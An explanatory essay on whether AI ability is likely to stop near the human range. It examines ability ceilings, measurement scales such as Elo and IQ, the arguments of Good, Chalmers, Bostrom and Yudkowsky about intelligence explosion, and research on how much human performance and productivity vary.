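# Is AI ability capped near the human range? What the differences among human minds show

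## What an ability ceiling is and how ability is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as playing chess, translating a letter or forecasting the weather. The human range for a task is the span from the weakest human performer to the best. A machine is superhuman at a task when it does better than the best human. If a machine can do what an average person does, is there a reason for it to stop there, or at the level of the best person?

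Many writers infer from the differences among people that there is no reason to expect AI ability to be capped near the human range. This inference combines three claims: that machines can match the best humans, that they can surpass them, and that they will do so soon after matching them. Someone could accept the first claim and doubt the second, or accept both and think that surpassing the best humans will take decades. To assess these claims, it helps to know what would count as a limit on ability and what the usual numbers for ability can express.

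### Three kinds of ceiling

An ability ceiling is a level of performance that a system cannot exceed. The limit may come from the task, the method or physics.

A task ceiling is the best score that any system could reach on a task. If a child spells every word correctly on a twenty-word test, for example, no adult or machine can score higher. In noughts and crosses, a careful player can always force a draw, so even a perfect opponent can do no better than draw. Where people already reach the task ceiling, no machine can achieve a superhuman score, though it may well finish sooner.

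A method ceiling is the best performance that one way of building or training a system can reach. Someone who types with two fingers gets faster for a few months, and then further practice adds little. Learning to type with ten fingers raises the limit. A method ceiling can therefore be real and still leave open what a different method would achieve.

A physical ceiling holds for every possible system, because computation, energy or the laws of physics set it. For example, a phone call through a satellite 36,000 kilometres up lags by about a quarter of a second in each direction, and no better handset will remove the lag, because the signal has to travel up and down again and cannot travel faster than light.

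None of these definitions refers to people. Anyone who holds that AI will stay near the human range has to say which ceiling keeps it there, and why that ceiling is close to the ability of the best people rather than well above or below it. The answer may differ from task to task.

Prediction has its own task ceiling, set by irreducible error, which is the part of the error that no system can remove with the information available. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and a forecaster knows only this. The best policy is to call heads on every toss, which is wrong 30 per cent of the time, and no amount of intelligence can improve on it. The ceiling depends on the information, so a forecaster with a high-speed camera trained on the coin as it leaves the hand might be wrong less often.

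Real cases are harder to judge because the odds are not given. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala uses the weather as an example. Forecasters have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and small initial errors grow as they forecast further ahead. Sotala says long-range prediction is limited by uncertainty in the data, uncertainty in the model and the computing time available. Only the uncertainty in the data is irreducible in the sense just given. A better model would reduce model error, and a faster computer would help with the computing time. A high error rate alone does not show how much of the error comes from each source.

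### Percentiles, standard deviations and Elo ratings

A percentile gives a person's rank within a comparison group. Someone at the 90th percentile on a test scores higher than 90 per cent of that group. The choice of group makes a great difference. A middling tournament chess player, for example, would rank near the top among all adults. Percentiles do not show how far apart people's scores are, just as the winner of a race holds the same rank whether the margin was a second or a minute. They are also limited for comparing machines with people, because a machine slightly better than the best human and a machine enormously better both outscore 100 per cent of people.

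The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. It is calculated by squaring each score's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Many human measurements roughly follow the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell-shaped curve in which about 68 per cent of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 per cent within two. Most IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. On a normal curve, an IQ of 115 is at about the 84th percentile, 130 at about the 98th and 145 at about the 99.9th. About a third of people therefore score between 100 and 115, while about 2 per cent score between 130 and 145, a range of the same width.

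Chess players have a number that expresses how far apart two competitors are. The physicist Arpad Elo began work on it in 1959 for the United States Chess Federation, and Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, describes it as a system in which a difference in ratings converts into a probability of scoring, and a scoring percentage converts back into a difference in ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the form of the rule now in common use gives the player's expected score per game as

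1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 200 points, −d/400 is −0.5, ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is 0.76. The stronger player should therefore collect about 76 points from 100 games, and the weaker player 24. At a gap of 400 points the stronger player's expected score is 0.91, or odds of ten to one. The formula uses 400 for historical reasons. According to the University at Buffalo's course page *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), American chess officials already treated 200 points as the width of one class of player, and dividing by twice that width gives the stronger player in a one-class gap an expected score close to a round 75 per cent.

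An expected score differs from a chance of winning. Seventy-six points from 100 games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses.

After an event, a player's new rating equals the old one plus *K* times the difference between the actual and the expected score, where *K* is a constant that, in Elo's account, ranges in practice from 10 to 32. With *K* at 32, a player rated 1600 who beats one rated 1800 gains about 24 points, because the expected score was 0.24 and the actual score was 1. A loss would have lowered the player's rating by about 8 points. Ratings thus depend entirely on results against other rated players, and Elo calls the scale open-ended and floating. Unlike percentiles, the scale does not stop at the best human, so a machine can be rated above every human player. But comparing a human's rating with one that a program earned only against other programs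 means little unless games between humans and programs link the two pools.

The statistician Arthur Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked the Elo formula against about 2.1 million games between people rated 2000 or more and found it largely accurate. It ignores the advantage of moving first, which he puts at about 35 rating points. It also slightly overstates how heavily a much stronger human will beat a weaker one, but understates this for chess programs rated above 2900. Wide rating gaps are therefore less reliable than narrow ones. A gap of 800 points implies that the weaker side scores about one point in a hundred games, and in practice such a gap is usually inferred through a chain of opponents rated in between.

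The open-ended scale does not remove the task ceiling either. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, a perfect player can score only half against another perfect player, and ratings near the top will bunch together. Berg found that equally rated people drew between 35 and 55 per cent of their games and equally rated programs between 46 and 84 per cent. In both groups, the share of draws rose with the ratings. We would expect this pattern near such a ceiling, though it does not prove that perfect chess is a draw.

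### Why "twice as intelligent" has no fixed meaning

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) sorted scales by which changes to the numbers lose no information. An ordinal scale only ranks things, so any change that keeps the order is allowed. His standard example is the hardness scale for minerals. On an interval scale, equal gaps mean equal differences but the zero is a convention, so one may multiply every value by a constant and add another constant. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, and the only change allowed is multiplying every value by a constant, as in converting inches to feet. It is therefore the only one of the three on which a value that is twice another remains so after a change of units.

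On a scale without a true zero, the ratio between two measurements depends on where someone chose to put the zero. For example, 80 degrees Fahrenheit is twice 40 numerically, but in Celsius the same two temperatures are about 26.7 and 4.4 degrees, a ratio of about six.

IQ scores have the same problem, perhaps a worse version of it. A test maker gives the test to a large sample of people and sets the scale so that their average score is 100. A score therefore shows where a person stands relative to other people, and it depends on who was in the sample and when they were tested. According to a Washington State University textbook, publishers periodically recalibrate the widely used Wechsler tests, and this work revealed the Flynn effect, the tendency of each generation to score higher than the last. James Flynn, for whom the effect is named, did not conclude that younger generations were necessarily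 more intelligent.

Stevens placed intelligence tests among ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales. Riot IQ's *Understanding IQ Scores* (2025), from a company that sells an IQ test, treats IQ as an interval scale, so that ten points mean the same amount anywhere along it. But Riot IQ, too, rejects the idea that a person with an IQ of 140 is twice as smart as one with an IQ of 70, since the ratio depends on the average and standard deviation chosen for the scale. If the founders of the field had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people, giving the same answers, would score about 767 and 300, a ratio of about 2.6.

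IQ scores also stop being meaningful above the level of the best human. If scores followed the bell curve even at the extremes, the top scorer among eight billion people would be a little over six standard deviations above the average, with an IQ of about 195. A machine with a claimed IQ of 300 would be more than thirteen standard deviations above the average, where there are no people to define what the score means.

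Elo ratings fall in between. Elo wrote that other numbers could have served as well and that only differences between ratings have real significance, so a player rated 2800 is not twice as good as one rated 1400. But a rating gap has a fixed meaning in terms of results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores.

Counts and times have true zeros, so it makes sense to say that one person solves twice as many problems in an hour as another, or needs half the time for a proof. But different tasks give different ratios, even in running. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, puts the fastest runners at about twice the speed of mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times over a mile. For minds, AI Impacts notes that no general measure makes sense across all the kinds that could exist, and that IQ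 and chess ratings are at best partial ones. It is most interested in how difficult it is to build a machine that performs at a given level, but offers no formal unit for this. Statements that the human range is "narrow" or "wide" need a scale attached, because a range that looks wide in Elo points may look narrow in years of engineering work, or the reverse.

### Speed, numbers and quality

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better, so it can do intellectual work that people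 in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom illustrates differences in quality with other animals, which do not acquire human abilities however intensively people train them. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* uses Einstein to illustrate two of the forms, describing a machine that arrives at general relativity within an hour of first considering the matter and a team of minds at Einstein's level.

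The ceilings on the three can differ because different things limit them. Speed depends on how fast the components are and how far apart they are. Bostrom says a neuron peaks at about 200 operations a second, against about two billion for a microprocessor, and that the fastest nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second. At that speed, a signal can cross a brain and return within ten milliseconds only if the brain is at most 0.6 metres across, or about 0.11 cubic metres for a sphere. Electronic systems can be far larger before signals take that long, but size and speed trade off in any machine.

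Software is easy to copy, but adding copies has a different limit, because not every job can be fully divided among them. If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, no number of extra workers at the same speed can finish it more than ten times faster. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet: a person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching side by side would be only somewhat faster than one.

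Quality is the hardest of the three to discuss in terms of ceilings because nobody knows how to multiply it. Ten times the speed or ten times the staff is easy to understand, but ten times the quality of thought has no clear meaning, for the same reasons that "twice as intelligent" has none. The reading group's guide adds that a system's quality can be improved in several ways.

Bostrom also distinguishes what each form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do in the long run. A fast mind, a large group and a deep thinker are good at different things, but each might eventually build the others, and then all three could reach the same results. On that view, a ceiling on a system's speed would hold only until the system, or a group of its copies, designed a faster successor. The remaining limits would come from the task and from physics.

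## The argument from average human to superhuman machines

The argument usually goes that ordinary people and geniuses have nearly the same brain, so a machine that matches ordinary people will soon surpass the geniuses. The full version needs six premises.

1. At many kinds of mental work, the best people do far better than average people.
2. The brains of the best people and of average people have nearly the same design.
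3. Machines will match the average person.
4. Builders can extend the method that brought machines to the average, at least as far as the level of the best people.
5. No ceiling of task, method or physics stops machines at the level of the best people.
6. Once machines have reached the average, further improvement comes quickly.

There are three separate conclusions:

- (A) Machines can reach the level of the best people.
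- (B) Machines can exceed that level.
- (C) Machines will exceed it soon after they reach the average.

The first four premises are enough for A. The two about people support the fourth, because if a small difference in brain design separates an average physicist from a great one, a small change in a machine's design might improve its ability as much. B also needs the fifth premise, since a machine could match the best people and then stop improving. C needs the sixth as well, because machines might pass the best people only after a century of slow improvement. Differences among people are evidence for the first two premises, but they give no direct evidence about abilities beyond the best person's or how many years machines would take to reach them.

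Albert Einstein's brain produced general relativity, so no law of physics forbids a physical system from working at that level. This does not prove that engineers can reach that level by their own methods.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known reason for expecting machines to keep improving after they pass people. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he imagined a machine "good enough" that people could use it to design a better one, and he expected an "explosion" from then on. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he replaced "good enough" with "ultraintelligent", which he defined as able to far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.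 Those machines could design better ones in turn, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

Good starts with a machine far better than any person, so he assumes B and explains what might happen afterwards. He does not rely on differences among people, and his definition leaves open how a machine gets from average ability to ultraintelligence. He also thought that computers were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people were more imaginative.

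The word "explosion" suggests speed but sets no timescale. Later summaries explicitly describe rapid progress. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, restates Good's idea with self-improving machines "quickly leaving human intelligence far behind". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe human-level AI leading "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Both papers came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

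### Yudkowsky's scale and Hofstadter's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the same institute, discussed the room for intelligence above the human level in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. He draws two scales of intelligence. The first reflects everyday experience and runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. The second places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and continues to the right. Yudkowsky calls the distance between the two people "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor. Both are much further from the chimpanzee than from each other.

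The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky, who reports that he was speechless, puts the disagreement down to a cultural gap, since he had grown up with science fiction in which the right end of the scale belongs to computers the size of planets. He admits that this is generalizing from fictional evidence, which is a fallacy. A reader commenting on *Seq Rerun My Childhood Role Model*, a later repost of the essay, says that Hofstadter has a deep personal respect for human intelligence and believes the singularity would be the end of humanity. That might explain why he disliked the diagram, but it isn't evidence of where Einstein belongs.

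The two men may have had different scales in mind. The line in the diagram has no unit. If it measures differences in brain design, Einstein and the village idiot belong close together. If it measures ability in theoretical physics, Einstein is far to the right, and most of humanity is near zero with the chimpanzee. On a scale of language ability, the two people would be close together and the chimpanzee far behind.

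The argument about machines needs a scale of engineering effort, because the fourth premise is about what builders can do. Similarity between brains is only a rough guide to this. A few genes might make a change in a growing brain that no engineer knows how to make in a machine. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has also raised the objection that people may differ as sound and faulty copies of one machine do. If so, nearly identical designs can perform very differently, and the difference would not be evidence of an easy way to improve on the sound copy. Hofstadter's objection therefore counts against the idea that the step from ordinary to outstanding must be small for a machine, but not against there being room above Einstein, since moving him to the right does not shorten the line.

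### Chalmers's extendible method

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treats the step from average to superhuman intelligence as a separate premise. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His extension premise is that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards, unless what he calls a defeater intervenes.

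He argues for it in three steps. If people create AI, they will use an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. They will then soon be able to extend the method. Extending it will yield AI+.

Not every method of creating human-level intelligence is extendible. Biological reproduction creates it, but, as Chalmers remarks, better sex does not produce genius babies. Brain emulation, the close simulation of a particular brain in a computer, has the same drawback. A perfect emulation of Einstein would establish A, but making the copy more exact would not make it a better physicist. Faster hardware would make it quicker, and Chalmers thinks that fast emulations, or large groups of them, could help people find an extendible method. He expects direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because programmers can nearly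 always improve a program or learning procedure that already works.

Chalmers regards the last two steps as true by definition and only the first as open to doubt. But his definition of an extendible method is too weak to make the last two true. Suppose a method easily takes a machine from the 50th percentile of human ability to the 70th and then stalls. It counts as extendible because it yields more intelligent systems, but it never yields AI+. The argument needs the premise that the method extends past the best human, and the history of software improvement supports this only loosely. Programs do improve, but some stop when they reach the limit of their method.

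A defeater, for Chalmers, is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He divides defeaters into two kinds:

- Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money.
- Motivational defeaters are disinclination and active prevention. People might decide against building AI+, or governments might forbid it. An AI+ might see no advantage in creating a successor.

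Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) finds Chalmers's reasoning problematic, and thinks the most serious problem is that human life may end before the singularity arrives. That is a situational defeater, so Chalmers's conclusion already allows for it. Either kind of defeater could prevent superhuman machines from ever existing, but neither would show that machine ability has a ceiling.

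Chalmers separately considers what he calls structural obstacles, which could put a ceiling on machine intelligence. Intelligence may have an upper limit near the human level, people may be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns may diminish. He illustrates diminishing returns with a 10 per cent gain in intelligence that leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Gains that keep halving in this way compound to no more than about 21 per cent. If each generation instead gained a steady 10 per cent, the forty-ninth would be more than a hundred times as capable as the starting point, assuming a scale on which such percentages are meaningful. Both series begin with the same 10 per cent gain, so observers could not tell from a first success beyond the human level which series they were in.

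Chalmers uses differences among people to support the idea of steady gains. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability separates Alan Turing from an average person, yet Turing's work led to the computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. If small differences in ability have such large effects, a slightly superhuman designer might achieve a great deal. The example depends on the difference being small, which Hofstadter disputed in the case of Einstein. If Turing was far above average, a large difference in ability produced a large difference in results, and the example gives no reason to expect a slightly better designer to produce more than slightly better designs.

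### Whether the best people mark a limit

B depends on the claim that there is nothing special about the top of the human range. Chalmers considers the objection that humans are at a limit point. They might be as intelligent as anything can be, or they might be at a local peak, with no easy path from systems like them to better ones. Or builders might be unable to create minds more intelligent than their own. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper bound. He also thinks a local peak is unlikely to trap designers, because designs can vary in an enormous number of ways and designers can jump to a promising design some distance from the current one.

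The reply about evolution is that a limit near the human level would be an unlikely coincidence. This is a good argument as long as nothing connects the supposed limit with people. It is weaker if the training method ties machines' ability to people's, as training on human writing may do, because a limit near the human level would then have a cause.

Yudkowsky gives more specific reasons in the 2008 essay. Evolution shaped people to hunt on the savanna and argue over who gets the meat, and he finds it amazing that Einstein managed to do physics with a brain shaped for that life. The brain has trillions of synapses, yet most people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. He also calculates that if an important insight takes at most five minutes, a person who sleeps eight hours a night has time for 5,760 a month.

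The multiplication example is sound for arithmetic, since a pocket calculator finds the product at once. The figure of 5,760 is much weaker evidence. Nobody has anywhere near that many important insights, but this may be because insights depend on earlier work, experiments and luck, which a better brain could only partly replace. Together, the examples make it hard to believe that the human brain is at a physical limit for thinking in general, but they don't show how much better a machine could do at physics.

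In a companion essay, *Einstein's Superpowers*, Yudkowsky argues against treating Einstein as a different kind of being. He writes that people confuse Einstein's fame with a rare inborn destiny, when other people of comparable brilliance never did anything of note. He suspects that most of them lacked an important problem, a new approach or the persistence to keep working for years. He does not claim that everyone could have been Einstein. A reader objected in the comments that choosing the right problem and avoiding the wrong turns may have been part of Einstein's ability. Even if the reader is right, the objection does little to weaken B. An unusual gift for choosing problems would make Einstein harder to match, but it would not by itself show that nobody and nothing could choose better.

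### Average scores by a different route

The fourth premise can fail even if machines far more able than the best people are possible, because a machine may reach the average by a method that can't take it much higher. Suppose an exam gives 60 marks for knowing facts and 40 for solving unfamiliar problems. An average candidate earns 30 for facts and 20 for problems, for a total of 50. A machine that knows many facts but can't solve unfamiliar problems might earn the same total, all of it for facts. A more talented candidate does better on both parts and approaches 100, but adding facts to the machine can raise its score to 60 at most.

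People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on many others, so a person's total score is a fair guide to their performance on the rest. Chalmers warns that such correlations among humans need not hold in artificial systems. An average total is therefore a much weaker guide to what a machine will do next than to what a person will do, and premise three can be true of a machine even if premise four is false of it.

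The same unevenness can also favour the machine. The *Superintelligence Reading Group* guide, written for readers of Bostrom's book, points out that people use "human-level" in various ways, and that a machine at least as good as people at every skill would be far better than people at many of them. Arithmetic and memory are obvious examples. If the machine in the example learns problem-solving last, its score rises from 50 marks to well above the average candidate's as soon as it reaches 20 on the problems, because it already has nearly full marks for facts.

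The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant" AI for systems that are superhuman in restricted applications and far below people elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reports that she uses the idea to criticize the assumption that AI progresses in a line from narrow AI to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. Such a system has no single moment at which it reaches the human average. Because C measures time from that moment, it has no definite starting point unless somebody names the task.

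### If intelligence is not one quantity

Some critics reject the line in the diagram altogether. They argue that intelligence is a collection of different abilities, and that the idea of superintelligence wrongly treats it as a single quantity that a machine can keep gaining. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer them in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and name the computer scientist Ernest Davis as one such critic.

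They concede most of the objection, agreeing that no single number can capture intelligence, that more computing hardware will not always produce a smarter machine, and that abilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they deny that these complications will stop AI close to the human range. They point out that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet people still outclass chimpanzees by a wide margin. A similar gap could open between machines and people.

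This is an effective answer to the argument that machines will stay near the human level because intelligence is complicated. A bottleneck could lie anywhere, and complexity alone gives no reason to place it near the level of the best human. But the chimpanzee comparison shows only that such a gap has opened once, not that another lies above people. Those who think human reasoning is universal, so that people can in principle understand anything any mind could, would deny that another gap of the same kind is possible.

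Chalmers had already worked out a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires a self-amplifying ability *G*, meaning that systems with more *G* are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. People must be able to create a system with more *G* than they have. There must also be another ability *H* that people care about and that rises when *G* rises far enough. For example, *G* might be skill at programming and *H* a particular kind of reasoning. If these conditions hold and no defeater intervenes, *G* will grow far beyond the human level and *H* will rise with it.

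This version requires a separate argument for each ability. Chalmers finds the link with *G* more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. He adds that the link can be indirect, since a better programmer might write a program with some ability that the programmer lacks. This change weakens A and B only slightly, because "the best human at this task" has a clear meaning without any general scale. The broader claim that machines will surpass people at nearly everything depends on the abilities being linked, which Chalmers calls a substantive open question.

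### From room above people to speed

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky claims that the village idiot and Einstein are close together in brain design and that there is a great deal of room above both. He doesn't say how long a machine would take to go from one to the other, and nothing in the essay supports converting the distance between brain designs into years of research. A reader could easily infer from the diagram that the machine would get there quickly, but that inference assumes that progress moves along the line at a steady pace.

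*What is superintelligence?* (2016), an explainer for general readers, uses a similar scale to discuss the speed of AI progress. It imagines an extended IQ scale, warning that IQ does not really work this way, on which rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, the village idiot 60, average humans 100 and Einstein 200. Einstein is further above the average person than the average person is above a rat, which is closer to Hofstadter's picture than to Yudkowsky's. A machine gaining five points a year would need 18 years to get from rat to average human and another 20 to reach Einstein. The explainer gets a "fast takeoff" by supposing that progress reaches a critical mass somewhere around the human level and then accelerates, so the speed comes entirely from that acceleration and not from the spacing of the scale.

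Elsewhere, Yudkowsky came closer to making a claim about speed. According to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* cites his suggestion that an "apparently sharp jump" in a machine's intelligence could come from anthropomorphism alone, because people judge the machine by human standards. The idea is that people treat the village idiot and Einstein as the two ends of the scale, so they would hardly notice a machine's progress below the first and would be astonished when it passed the second. The jump may be only apparent, since a machine improving at a steady rate could give the same impression.

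Readers have disagreed about what the 2008 essay claims. Some think it predicts that AI will pass quickly through the human range, and they treat slow progress there as evidence against it. Others read it as a claim only about how much room exists in principle. The wording better supports the second reading, although Yudkowsky later made a concession that some readers took to be about speed.

The argument for C therefore needs separate support for the sixth premise. Bostrom expresses the rate of improvement as the design effort that people and machines apply, divided by how hard the system is to improve, which he calls recalcitrance. Improvement speeds up if effort grows faster than recalcitrance, as it might once machines do much of the design work. Faster hardware could also speed it up. Chalmers quotes a 1996 calculation by Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles after every two years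 of work by the designers. Once the designers are machines, each doubling halves the time to the next, so the intervals are two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. They add up to four years, by the end of which speed would be infinite. Physics rules out infinite speed, and Yudkowsky had stopped endorsing the estimate by the time Chalmers wrote.

Yudkowsky later treated the matter as unsettled. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) poses open questions about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system improves when it uses its gains in intelligence to make itself smarter. Critics have also noted that speed is a separate assumption. Idle Words' talk *Superintelligence* lists the timescale as its own premise among those behind the fear of runaway AI.

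How demanding the sixth premise is depends on what "soon" means. Chalmers stipulates "within decades" for each step after human-level AI. He thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable, and notes that some would say days for the step from AI+ to AI++. Thirty years of ordinary engineering progress might satisfy "within decades". Taking that step in a few days would require machines to do the improving themselves, without diminishing returns. The time machines took to get from beginner to champion in particular games offers some evidence on the slower versions of the premise, but people did most of the improving in those cases.

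## How much people differ in tests, expertise and work

The case for superhuman machines starts from the premise that the best people far outperform average people at many kinds of mental work. Measurements support this premise, but the size of the gap varies widely. One psychologist found that the most able person in a thousand outperforms the least able by a factor of two or three on most traits, while managers have heard for half a century that one programmer can be worth ten others, or even 28. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tasks, samples and ways of comparing people.

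### Wechsler's small ratios

The best-known case for a narrow range comes from David Wechsler, the psychologist who created the Wechsler intelligence tests. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), he remarks that astronomy has hundreds of constants, but hardly anyone had looked for constants in human abilities because investigators were so intent on showing how much people differ. According to a review from the time, Wechsler begins the book by granting that the range of ability looks almost limitless when one compares an Einstein or a Shakespeare with the average person, and then asks how far apart the least and most able people really are.

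He concluded that people differ fairly little. He left out the most extreme cases and divided a value near the top of a group of about a thousand people by a value near the bottom. For most traits, the ratio was no more than two or three.

Such ratios make sense for height, running speed or the number of digits a person can repeat, but not for IQ scores, which have no true zero. Wechsler also started from the literal meaning of "capacity", which is volume, such as that of a skull or a pair of lungs. In Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer disagrees with the conclusions of this analysis but considers Wechsler's chapter an important turning point in the history of intelligence testing.

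The gap between people also depends on the difficulty of the task, and people who are close together in simple capacities can be far apart in demanding work. AI Impacts gives the example of a Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100, so the ratio between those scores is infinite. If the same students took a test in long division, most would get nearly every answer right, and the ratio would be close to one.

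### How modest advantages multiply

William Shockley, a physicist who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, suggested how modest differences in ability might lead to very large differences in output. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he counted the papers and patents of staff at several laboratories and university departments. Their output was roughly log-normal, meaning that its logarithm followed a bell curve, so each equal step up the curve multiplied output by the same factor. Most people published little and a few published a great deal. The top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive.

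The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* describes one of Shockley's explanations, in which a researcher has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper. They include finding a good problem, recognizing a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and persisting when a journal asks for changes. The rate of publication is proportional to the product of the chances of clearing each hurdle, so someone 50 per cent better than average at all eight will publish about 26 times (1.5⁸) as much as the average researcher. Such people are rare. If the eight abilities were independent, only one person in 256 would be even slightly above the median on all of them. Anyone hopeless at a single step will publish almost nothing.

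In *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, the physicist Clarence Zener (1968) applied a simpler version of the model to Shockley's data. He assumed that each factor could lie anywhere between zero and a maximum, with every value equally likely. The average is then half the maximum for one factor, a quarter for the product of two and an eighth for the product of three. At the Los Alamos laboratory, 161 men had published 258 papers in four years, an average of 1.6 each. With three factors, the maximum should be eight times that, or about 13 papers. The predicted curve was close to the observed one, in which more than a third of the men published nothing. In this model, the best possible researcher publishes eight times as much as the average but is only twice as good as average on each factor.

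The fit does not show what the three factors are. Zener proposed curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour, which he had long told students were required for success in research, but he measured none of them. Equipment or a helpful supervisor could multiply a person's output in the same way. Readers of the blog post suggested the Matthew effect instead, in which early success attracts money and collaborators, who bring further success. Two equally able researchers could then end up with very different outputs because one had a lucky first year. The post's writer prefers the hurdles explanation, partly because it is more encouraging, but concedes that the Matthew effect may be the true cause.

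Everyone in the sample had already won a research job, so the spread among all adults must be wider. But Los Alamos is a weapons laboratory, and some of the men with no papers may have done good work they could not publish, which would make the staff look more unequal than they were.

### The spread of output across jobs

Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, estimated that the standard deviation of employees' output was about 19 per cent of the average in jobs of low complexity, 32 per cent in jobs of medium complexity and 48 per cent in jobs of high complexity. It was considerably larger in sales jobs.

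The researchers corrected the raw figures for measurement error, which exaggerates the differences among workers, and for selection by employers, who reduce those differences by turning away or dismissing many of the people who would do worst. The second correction relies on an estimate of how those people would have performed.

If the average worker in a highly complex job produces 100 units, the standard deviation is 48. A worker two standard deviations above average, who does better than about 98 per cent of colleagues, produces 100 + 2 × 48 = 196 units, or 1.96 times the average. In a low-complexity job, a worker of the same rank produces 1.38 times the average.

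A worker two standard deviations below average in the complex job produces 4 units. The strong worker produces 49 times as much, though still less than twice the average. Large ratios between the best and the worst often arise this way, because the worst get almost nothing done. The formula gives a negative output at three standard deviations below average, so output in such a job cannot follow a bell curve exactly.

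In a heavy-tailed distribution, very high values are far more common than in a bell curve. Suppose that each time output doubles, only a quarter as many people reach that level. This table shows output as a multiple of the average under the bell curve and under this heavy-tailed distribution.

| Rank | Bell curve, standard deviation 48% of the average | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 44 (two standard deviations up on the bell curve) | 1.96 | 3.3 |
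| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.3 | 500 |

The two assumptions give moderately different estimates for a good worker, but their estimates for a one-in-a-million worker differ by a factor of about 150.

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that real performance has the heavy tail. They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, with measures such as publications, award nominations, votes and career home runs. They excluded supervisors' ratings because firms often tell supervisors to grade on a bell curve, so the ratings follow one however performance is actually distributed. They fitted both a normal curve and a power law, the kind of heavy tail used in the table, to each sample and calculated a statistic that grows as the fit gets worse.

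The first of their five studies covered 490,185 researchers who had published in the top five journals in each of 54 academic fields between January 2000 and June 2009. The power law fitted the data better than the normal curve in every field, with an average misfit of 23,888 against more than 44 trillion.

The second number is so large mainly because under a normal curve almost nobody is far from the average, so a few prolific authors are enough to produce an enormous misfit. Researchers also needed at least one article in those journals to enter the sample, and they averaged fewer than two, so the counts pile up at the lowest possible value and cannot fit a symmetrical curve well. Every author of an article received full credit for it, so the head of a large laboratory could get credit for the whole staff's articles.

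A reply in the same journal, *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, attributes the extreme results to the measures. It lists seven conditions a measure must meet to support conclusions about the distribution of performance, including that it reflects behaviour and combines many behaviours. A count of articles in five journals depends partly on editors and co-authors, and a count of home runs covers only one part of a baseball player's job. O'Boyle and Aguinis had good reason to distrust supervisors' ratings, which hide differences between workers, but the measures they used instead can exaggerate those differences.

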